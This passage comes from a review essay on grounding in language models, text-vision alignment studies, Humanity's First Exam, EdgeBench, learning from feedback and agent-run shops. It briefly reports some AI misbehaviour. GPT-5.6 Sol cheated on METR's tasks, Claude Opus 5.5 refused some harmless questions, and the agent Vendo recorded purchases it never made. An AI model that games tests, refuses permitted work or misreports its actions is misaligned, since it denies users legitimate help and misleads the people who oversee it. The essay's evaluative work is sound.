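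More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough for grounding in narrow domains. Some models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the position and affect which moves the models predict. On this account, images and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things. A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels, unless its training favoured states that carry information about the scene.

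Some philosophers remain unconvinced. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean, a requirement that neither reply addresses. "The bank is closed" may be about a lender or a riverside path, depending on what the speaker intends, and the paper argues that language models have no such intentions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of the blog post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This objection shows how modest Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim is but does not refute it, because they claim only that a model's states can refer to things and expressly make no claim about understanding.

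An agent needs to identify particular things as well as know what kinds of thing words refer to. In the online shop, an agent could use "payment file" correctly in general and still edit the wrong copy. Training on text can teach a model what mugs are, but not how many are on a particular table. How much general structure a model learns from text is therefore a separate question from how accurately it perceives the situation in front of it.

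### Comparing text models with vision models

If text carries much of the world's structure, a model trained only on text and a model trained only on images should represent things in similar ways. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, whether the data are text, images or sound. They called this the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis".

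A network represents each input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar inputs similar vectors. Researchers can't compare the vectors of two networks directly, because the numbers in them stand for different things. They compare neighbours instead. They take n pictures with captions and find, for each picture, the k other pictures that the vision model places closest to it. They then find the k captions that the language model places closest to that picture's caption. The score for the picture is

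(number of items on both lists) / k,

and the alignment of the two models is the average over all n pictures. If k is 10 and the lists for a photograph of a harbour have three items in common, its score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about k/n by chance.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k = 10, and found that better language models aligned more closely with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far larger collections. With 1,024 pictures, the alignment between the language model OpenLlama and the vision model DINOv2 was 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance. With 15 million pictures, the alignment fell to 0.008.

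The larger collection makes the test stricter. In a small one, a car's nearest neighbours in both models may be the few other vehicles available. Among millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption that names the same make. Two language models, or two vision models, still had alignments of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone does not explain the collapse. When Koepke and colleagues let k grow to 1% of each collection, the alignment between text and images stayed stable, so the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but not on fine distinctions within them.

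The trend with scale also weakened. In a collection of a million pictures, with k still at 10, better language models no longer aligned more closely with DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pictures. For four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the straight line relating older models' scores to their alignment predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. For two measures closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued. The comparison used only one family of vision models, so it does not show what would happen if vision and language models improved together.

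Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write image captions of up to 500 words. More detailed captions improved the alignment between text and vision models, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words. On a measure dominated by broad distinctions, agreement between text and vision models was 83 to 92% of that between two vision models, but it was only 51 to 58% on a measure that compared the full pattern of similarities between images.

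These results support the reply to premise 2 for general categories, and they count against the idea that scaling makes text and vision models alike. But low alignment does not mean that text models lack the finer facts, because this measure compares how models organize information, and two models can organize the same information differently.

### Following a description of an unknown language

The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which. A 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues described language models in a similar way, calling them "stochastic parrots". Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the strong version of this view, that models rely only on superficial patterns in text. They described invented languages in plain English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct results look very unlike ordinary text, so a model that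 relied on familiar patterns would get them wrong. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a base version of Llama-3-70B, and Qwen3-32B with and without written reasoning, running each 50 times on every rule.

In one experiment, GPT-4o and the base Llama model received prompts listing letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt described these pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's median story. When the prompt gave the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English, they made up 0.2%, so GPT-4o was not merely repeating pairs from the prompt. The base Llama model showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

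In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb, ending in "-qw", after each verb. Verbs that appear close together in English usually have related meanings. When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs.

The hardest tasks required translating between two invented systems with about 15 rules. The ending "-qw", for example, marked the past tense in one and the future in the other. In a harder version, the correct answer was mostly numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen occasionally translated a text exactly.

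This is good evidence against the strong parrot view, since even a few exact translations are very hard to explain by familiar word patterns. It is not evidence of grounding, because the rules relate symbols to other symbols, and Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately avoided tasks that depend on sensory experience. A sufficiently clever system that had learned only from text, like the octopus in the thought experiment, could pass.

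Zimmerman and colleagues also warn against trusting benchmarks. OLMo-2 had scored 85.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its typical answer to the harder translation task had nothing measurable in common with the correct one. They conclude that many benchmarks have not been shown to require the ability they are meant to measure. The translation task may also be hard for a separate reason, since models did worse whenever they had to express familiar ideas in unfamiliar symbols. The models tested are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the warning applies to any benchmark.

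### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably current models answer questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, 58% of which include an image. They are divided into 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as the names or the layout.

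The researchers chose questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the exam concentrates on models' weak points and does not represent everyday use. To check that the original questions were easy, they gave each one to four people without calculators or other tools, and kept it only if at least three answered correctly. People answered 90.8% of the remaining questions correctly and typically needed about a minute.

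Kelly and colleagues gave each question six times to each of 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had finished collecting questions. The models had no tools either. The main score is the chance that a model would be right in four attempts at each of the four questions in a group, or 16 answers in all. If it answered question j correctly c_j times out of six, its score for the group is

C(c₁,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₂,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₃,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₄,4)/C(6,4),

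where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. One wrong answer in the 24 attempts lowers the score for the group from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts at that question avoid the mistake.

The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they answered only 86% correctly on all 16 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on one attempt and 92.4% on all 16. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

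According to Kelly and colleagues, leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability, since they solve nearly every group of four questions at least once in 16 attempts. But a model can meet that standard even if it always fails one of the four. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.8% of questions on one attempt and 97.9% in at least one of four, so it failed about 2% of the questions almost every time. If its mistakes were random, it would have had only a 70% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. Its remaining failures seem to reflect a lack of ability, at least with those particular images and wordings. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed and half from inconsistency.

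There is no human score to compare with the 86%, because people answered only the original questions, and only once. Comparing which kinds of question were hardest for people and for models is more informative. On the larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate when they had to look at something (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%). The models' single-attempt scores on the final questions were highest on mathematics and procedures (98%) and lowest on vision (83%).

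Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases and found almost the same share of visual errors. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and missed the changed detail, as one would expect if it were repeating patterns from its training data.

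Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models consistently fail on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual tasks, such as counting separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, scored 10.6%. Newer models may do much better, since GPT-5.5 is well behind the leaders on Humanity's First Exam.

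### Can reasoning make up for poor perception?

Kelly and colleagues ran most models at more than one level of reasoning effort. Their results for five models show the share of groups in which all 16 answers would be right:

| Model | Mathematics and procedures, low effort | Highest effort tested | Vision, low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
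| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% | 75.2% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 29 reasoning tokens per question at low effort and 6,616 at high effort. The extra reasoning raised its score by 42 percentage points in mathematics and procedures but only 3 in vision. Across all 18 models, more effort raised scores by an average of 26 points on questions about applying rules to symbols and 2 points on counting objects in a picture. The vision category has only 51 groups, so differences of a few points for a single model may be due to chance.

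A model can reason only with the information it has taken in. If its internal representation of a picture is the same whether four or five mugs have no steam, nothing it writes afterwards can depend on the difference, so neither a longer chain of steps nor a vote among several answers will bring it closer to the right number.

Reasoning helps more when the representation contains the necessary information but a quick answer fails to use it. For example, a model might count the mugs in an image one by one instead of estimating their number at a glance. This may be why Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points in vision. Reasoning cannot recover information that the representation lacks. To get that information, the model has to look at the image again in a different way, such as by enlarging part of it, which requires a tool or some other action.

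Newer models have improved at perception by much more than extra effort usually adds. On the vision questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better data or training methods. Skill with symbols also doesn't guarantee good perception. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored almost the same on mathematics and procedures, at 92.5% and 93.3%, but GPT-6 Astra was 26 points ahead in vision.

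## Learning from the results of actions

Throughout a task, agents repeat a loop in which they act, get a result from the environment, and use it to choose their next action. Enlarging part of a picture and counting the mugs again is a small example. The project page for ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for this process, divides the loop into four steps: attempt, observe, absorb and improve.

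Some results are much more informative than others. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of 64 functions. A test that only passes or fails gives the agent at most one bit of information, so the agent needs six tests, each halving the number of functions that could contain the fault. An error message that names the faulty function gives the agent all six bits at once.

### Fast, accurate, cheap and reversible feedback

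Environments differ in how quickly they return results, how reliable those results are, how many resources each attempt uses, and whether an agent can undo its mistakes.

| Environment | Time to a result | Accuracy | Cost of an attempt | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Seconds to hours | Exact, for the statement as written | Very low | Yes |
| Software tests | Seconds to hours | Exact, for the cases tested | Low | Yes, on a copy of the code |
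| Simulated robot | Seconds to minutes | As good as the simulator | Low | Yes, by resetting |
| Physical robot | Seconds to minutes | Some sensor error | Moderate | Not if something breaks |
| Protein laboratory | Days to weeks | Some measurement error | High | No, the materials are gone |
| Shop | Weeks | Very noisy | Real money | Rarely |

Speed and cost limit how many attempts an agent gets, and accuracy affects how much it can learn from each. Halving the random error of an average takes four times as many measurements. An agent that can't undo its mistakes also has good reason to avoid experiments that might teach it something.

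Exact feedback can still measure the wrong thing, as it did when the online shop's tests passed on an unused copy of the payment file and when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks.

### Learning in the context and in the weights

An agent can store what it learns in its context (the text it is currently reading) or in files of notes. This kind of learning is quick. If a supplier emails that it never delivers on Mondays, the agent can use that fact in its next order. But once the fact drops out of the context, the agent can use it only if it has saved the fact and opens the right file at the right time. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context in 20 days.

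Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The common method described earlier reduces each attempt to a single score, so it needs many attempts to teach what an agent could learn from one email. The model retains what it learns and doesn't have to look it up. But changing the weights affects everything else the model does, which is risky. Training on mathematics, for example, made Qwen worse at calling tools. The change also applies to every user, so it is a poor way to store a local fact, such as one bakery being closed on Mondays.

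### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should get most of their data from their own actions. They think imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it better than people in many important fields. High-quality human data is running out, and no existing data contains theorems or technologies that people haven't discovered yet. Data from an agent's own actions can keep improving as the agent does. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

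They expect agents to change in four ways. Agents will learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. They will act through computers, sensors and instruments as well as through dialogue. They will plan by predicting how their actions will affect the world. Their rewards will come from the consequences of their actions, whereas today an expert often judges an action before its results are known. In one example, a grounded reward comes from a person reporting how a cake tasted after eating it, rather than from an expert rating the recipe.

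A single measured reward can be a poor guide to what people want. For example, an agent told to maximise a user's step count might neglect the user's sleep. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines many measurements and changes in response to the user's feedback. They admit that this doesn't guarantee the agent will pursue the right goal.

The premise about data has held up least well. Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data was slowing, but Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining has since improved faster. Some of that gain may come from data that models generated themselves, which would be consistent with Silver and Sutton's argument.

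Silver has since taken a more radical position. His new company uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investor Sequoia Capital. The 2025 paper didn't call for this, and described current technology as a sufficient foundation if developers chose the right algorithms.

### LeCun's case for world models

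LeCun also thinks that training on text leaves out something essential, but he wants systems to need less trial and error. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He attributes this to a world model, which predicts how a situation will change. A system that relied on reinforcement learning alone might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast makes the car skid, whereas the teenager can foresee the skid and slow down.

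In LeCun's design, the world model f takes the current state s and a possible action a, and predicts the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

A cost function C measures how undesirable each state is. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost, C(s(1)) + C(s(2)) + … + C(s(T)). It then carries out the first part of that sequence, observes the result and plans again.

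The world model learns mostly by observation. LeCun proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture, which predicts an abstract representation of the next video frame instead of every pixel. He argues that much of the detail in a frame, such as the movement of individual leaves, is unpredictable and irrelevant, and an abstract representation can leave it out.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tested this approach in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The network could then control robot arms in two laboratories it had no data from, picking up and placing objects by planning towards a picture of the goal. This result supports LeCun's claim that watching can replace much of the practice, at least for short and simple movements.

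LeCun's argument doesn't show that language models lack a world model. Their training data includes many records of commands followed by results, and predicting those results well requires some model of what the commands do. The argument would be stronger if language models turned out to need a new architecture to plan physical actions.

### Does reinforcement learning already provide experience?

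One reply to Silver and Sutton is that laboratories already do what they recommend. A model that repairs software during reinforcement learning produces its own attempts, and the tests return a reward based on what the code does. Developers can add browsers, simulators and games, and train one model in thousands of environments. This counts as experience for the argument about data, because no person has to demonstrate the solution.

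The reply is weaker on learning after deployment. A model trained in thousands of online shops may learn how payment systems usually fail, but it can't learn from that training that a particular shop changed its refund rules yesterday. If users allow it, developers can train the next model on records of what deployed agents did. Those lessons aren't available until that model is released, and it probably shouldn't contain facts about one customer's business.

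A better version of the reply is that reinforcement learning can teach a model how to learn within a task. If developers reward the model for succeeding after several failures, they strengthen habits such as reading error messages closely, changing one thing at a time and keeping the best version so far. The model stores these habits in its weights and uses them to learn from new facts in its context. Silver and Sutton allow for this, since they count adaptation in context as a form of learning. That leaves the question of how much agents can learn this way, and for how long.

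### EdgeBench

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, is the largest study of this question. The researchers gave agents 134 tasks and let them work on each for at least 12 hours. There were 39 tasks in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. Experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task for which the researchers recorded their time.

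The agents could get feedback by running any number of tests and simulations in their own workspace, or by submitting their work to a separate judge. The judge used hidden tests or grading criteria and returned scores or comments. The benchmark also scored the agents' current work at regular intervals without notifying them.

Five models attempted every task three times. These are their average scores out of 100 for the best work they had produced so far:

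| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

The average scores followed a log-sigmoid curve, the same S-shape that Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, but with hours of interaction in place of training computation. On average, the curves accounted for 99.8% of the variation in average scores over time (mean R² = 0.998). Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour runs predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point. The same shape also fitted 72-hour runs, though only two models did these, on 18 tasks.

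The curve implies steeply diminishing returns. With a ceiling of 55 points, a midpoint of 50 minutes and a steepness of 1, it matches the published scores for Claude Opus 4.8 to within about 0.2 points. The model reached three quarters of its 12-hour score in the first two hours, and on this curve another 12 hours would add less than two points.

The R² of 0.998 is high partly because of how the scores are calculated. A best score so far can never fall, and averaging hundreds of such scores produces a smooth curve almost regardless of how the agents learn. Three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. A straight line on a logarithmic time scale fitted clearly worse, with an error of 0.72 points. The data therefore show that progress levels off, but they give little reason to prefer this formula to the other S-shaped curves.

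Zhu and colleagues also offer a theory of why the curve has this shape. They treat a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes neighbouring ones easier. If x is the share achieved so far, progress is proportional to x(1 − x), because the agent needs both achievements to build on and others still to reach. They assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required, so progress depends on the logarithm of time.

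To test whether agents learned from experience or just got more chances to be lucky, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, averaged 36.1. This is good evidence that continuity helps, but some of the difference may have little to do with learning. An agent that needs five hours to write a large program can finish it in the 12-hour run without learning anything, but it can't finish in a two-hour run.

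A larger context also helped. With a context of a million tokens instead of 200,000, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher on 42 tasks after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. The model could save files in both cases, so notes did not fully replace direct access to earlier work.

The best-known result is that learning speed doubled about every three months. Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which models made similar first attempts, averaging about 7 points, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their previous best, though not all newer models submitted more often.

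This supports the idea that training can improve learning within a task. But models with similar first attempts may still differ in what they know, and a model that knows more about the subject may make better use of feedback. The doubling can't continue for long on these tasks, since a score that starts at 7 can rise by at most 93 points. Two hours is also too short to measure how much an agent retains over weeks.

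### What the average can hide

Average scores can rise smoothly even if no agent improves gradually. Every agent might score zero on a task until it has one crucial idea, and 100 afterwards. If the ideas come after an hour on some tasks and after ten on others, the sudden jumps average out to a smooth rise, and with a suitable spread of times the average follows the log-sigmoid curve exactly. The curve may therefore describe how difficulty varies between tasks more than how agents learn, much as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard rate appear to fall.

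Individual EdgeBench runs look uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one, GPT-5.5 had to use the original data to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. It first built a crude but complete analysis that the judge could score. It then broke the mismatch between its result and the published signal into smaller problems, such as aligning the two detectors.

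The agent made its largest jump in the fifth hour, after scores for the separate parts showed that its estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were the weakest. It concentrated on the masses used in that calculation and raised that part's score from 64 to 89 in 17 submissions. Its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 during the run. Without these separate scores, the agent would have found it much harder to identify the weakest part.

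A ceiling of 55 is also ambiguous, because a model could reach it by scoring 55 on every task or by completing 55% of the tasks and achieving nothing on the others. The difference would matter a great deal to a user with one task to complete. Averages also vary by field. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 43 in software and 14 in formal mathematics.

EdgeBench leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is visual, because poor vision could be mistaken for poor learning. That is reasonable for a study of learning, but it means the results are little evidence of how perception and long-horizon autonomy combine. EdgeBench also keeps only the best score, which hides any damage the agent did along the way that a user would be left with outside a test.

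### Exact feedback: the Riemann hypothesis

Proof checkers provide the most reliable feedback. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, covers the announcement. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed.

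The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that checks confirmed the result, its extension to a wider family of functions, and a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

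No one could write a proof that long without a checker. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncaught error, the chance that all 17 million lines were correct would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects a faulty step and shows where it is, so an agent can fix it and continue.

Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows that a model can contribute original reasoning at the highest level and sustain it over an enormous amount of work, but not that Claude could have chosen the approach alone. The goal was also fully specified in advance, and Lean could check the result without contact with the physical world.

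### Slow feedback: protein design

A protein designer has to wait for laboratory tests to learn whether a design works. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to bind to particular target molecules, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About one design in nine bound to its target, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), by UA.News.

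That rate can be useful because a laboratory can test many designs at once. At 11%, a batch of 20 would have a 90% chance of including at least one that binds, if the designs succeed or fail independently. An agent that had to wait for each result before making its next design would progress far more slowly. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the 11% rate shows what a general model can do with expert tools. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, and testing whether a protein is safe and effective in people takes years.

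### Physical feedback: robots

Robots need feedback many times a second. General-purpose language models can now control them, although nobody designed the models for it. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, compared an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, with eight systems trained specifically on robot movements. The test was also a simulation, with 26 household, retail and industrial tasks for a two-armed mobile robot. GPT-6 Astra received a written description of one demonstration for each task, the camera images and the positions of the robot's parts. It then chose points for the arms and base to move to. This table shows the percentage of successful attempts for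 the main systems:

| System | All tasks | Tasks that require moving around | Tabletop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM-α (specialist) | 55.3 | 60.2 | 42.1 |
| InternW0-Δ (specialist) | 49.2 | 55.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen-RobotManip (specialist) | 45.6 | 43.9 | 50.0 |
| π0.5 (specialist) | 41.4 | 45.9 | 29.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 46.7 | 56.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra with InternW0-Δ | 56.0 | 64.3 | 33.6 |

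GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 73.2% on short tasks, higher than every specialist, but its rate on long tasks was 27.3%, lower than the specialists'. This drop is roughly what we would expect if a long task were equivalent to four short ones in a row, each with the same chance of success, although long tasks may be harder in other ways.

A "long" task is much shorter here than in software, where the same model family can do days' worth of programming. The simulator stopped every attempt after at most 5,000 steps, at 30 steps per second, so even the longest tasks allowed less than three minutes of handling objects, and the models still had trouble with them.

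This is partly because GPT-6 Astra planned a series of movements, carried them out and only then looked again, so it could not correct a slip as it happened. It also had to judge exactly where objects touched from ordinary camera images. On tasks that required precise contact, it succeeded only 11.3% of the time. But it was good at noticing failed attempts and trying again, and its results varied less than the specialists' when the objects, backgrounds or wording changed.

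Combining the two kinds of system raised the success rate and more than halved the number of tokens per success. The general model planned and watched for mistakes, while the specialist controlled most of the movements. However, GPT-6 Astra often gave the specialist tasks it was bad at, and the robot dropped more objects when control passed back to the general model.

These results are also relevant to LeCun's argument. The two best specialists, OpenWAM-α and InternW0-Δ, are world action models, which learn to predict both future images and actions. But Fast-WAM, another world action model, came last with 25.6%. GPT-6 Astra came third without any training on robot movements, so basic control doesn't require a separate world model. One may well help with fine contact, where none of the systems did well.

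### Commercial feedback: the model-run shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent lost money at first, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared in the project's second phase.

People did most of the learning in that second phase. Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius software that showed what each item had cost. It also told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which was among the most effective changes. A second agent, added as chief executive, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents having the same underlying model and so the same blind spots.

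By June 2026 the vending business was going well enough that Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, doubted that people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Another agent, Vendo, had more trouble when about 25 journalists asked it to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, so it couldn't rely on its notes to extend its memory. It then ordered everything the night before the conference.

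Andon Labs' larger businesses have done worse. The company gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Five months later $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the policy it had written.

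A café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent using Google's Gemini, had similar problems. Mona arranged electricity, permits and suppliers, but also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs' account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). An Andon Labs employee told the Associated Press that Mona kept making ordering mistakes because it forgot past orders once they dropped out of its limited context. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café had taken in $5,700 by May and spent more than $16,000. In November, most days still brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

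It is hard for anyone to learn from so few sales. Suppose a lower price would raise average purchases from 10 to 12 a day. If daily purchases vary at random around those averages, the agent would need about 22 days at each price before the difference was twice its standard error. By then the season may have changed, and the first weeks may no longer be in the agent's context. By contrast, GPT-5.5 received 224 scores on its gravitational-wave analysis in 12 hours.

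Simulating a business gives results sooner than running a real one. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, compared with $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark can show whether a model stays organised over a simulated year, but not whether real customers would buy what it sells.

The real losses are weak evidence of poor commercial judgement, because many new cafés lose money and no person ran a comparable shop in the same place with the same budget. The agent's failure to remember its own orders and rules is better evidence of a weakness, since those facts were available to it without market research. An employee of the San Francisco shop told IEEE Spectrum that Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor, and kept asking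 him to remove it.

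## Whether gains in one ability raise the others

An agent like Luna can run a shop and still misread a photograph of the shop floor. Such gaps would matter less if improving one ability also improved the others, because developers could focus on the easiest one to train and do less work on the rest. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing many models' scores across many benchmarks, and by training models on one kind of task and testing them on others.

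### Reducing a table of scores to one number

Principal component analysis measures how well a single number per model can stand in for a whole table of scores. Suppose four models take a mathematics test and a software test:

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2025 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 40 |

The analysis first rescales each test to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Model A then scores −1.34 in mathematics and −0.45 in software, and model B scores −0.45 and −1.34. The main component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that preserves as much of the variation between models as possible. For two positively correlated tests, it is proportional to their plain sum, which is −1.79 for A and B and +1.79 for C and D. The rest of the variation is in the difference between the scores (mathematics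 minus software), which is −0.89 for A and C and +0.89 for B and D. The squares of these figures are 3.2 and 0.8, so the main component accounts for 3.2/(3.2 + 0.8), or 80%, of the variance. The two stronger models score higher on this component than the two weaker ones, but C and D have the same score.

The share depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If each of m tests has the same correlation r with every other, the main component's share is

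(1 + (m − 1) × r) / m.

In the example, m is 2 and r is 0.6, which again gives 80%. If the tests were unrelated, the main component would still account for 50% of the variance of two tests, but only about 8% of the variance of twelve.

### One component in real benchmarks

In 2024 Ruan and colleagues used components of benchmark scores to predict how models would perform on other tasks, including agent tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), they computed the components from raw scores and turned them into predictions with an S-shaped curve. The method uses existing models, so researchers don't have to train new ones.

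Analyses of newer models have also found one dominant component. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two configurations. The main component accounted for 79.4% of the variance on twelve benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only about half. It used more varied tests, including video, games and computer use, and had to estimate many missing scores.

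Epoch AI also publishes a combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a, and fits them so that the expected score is close to

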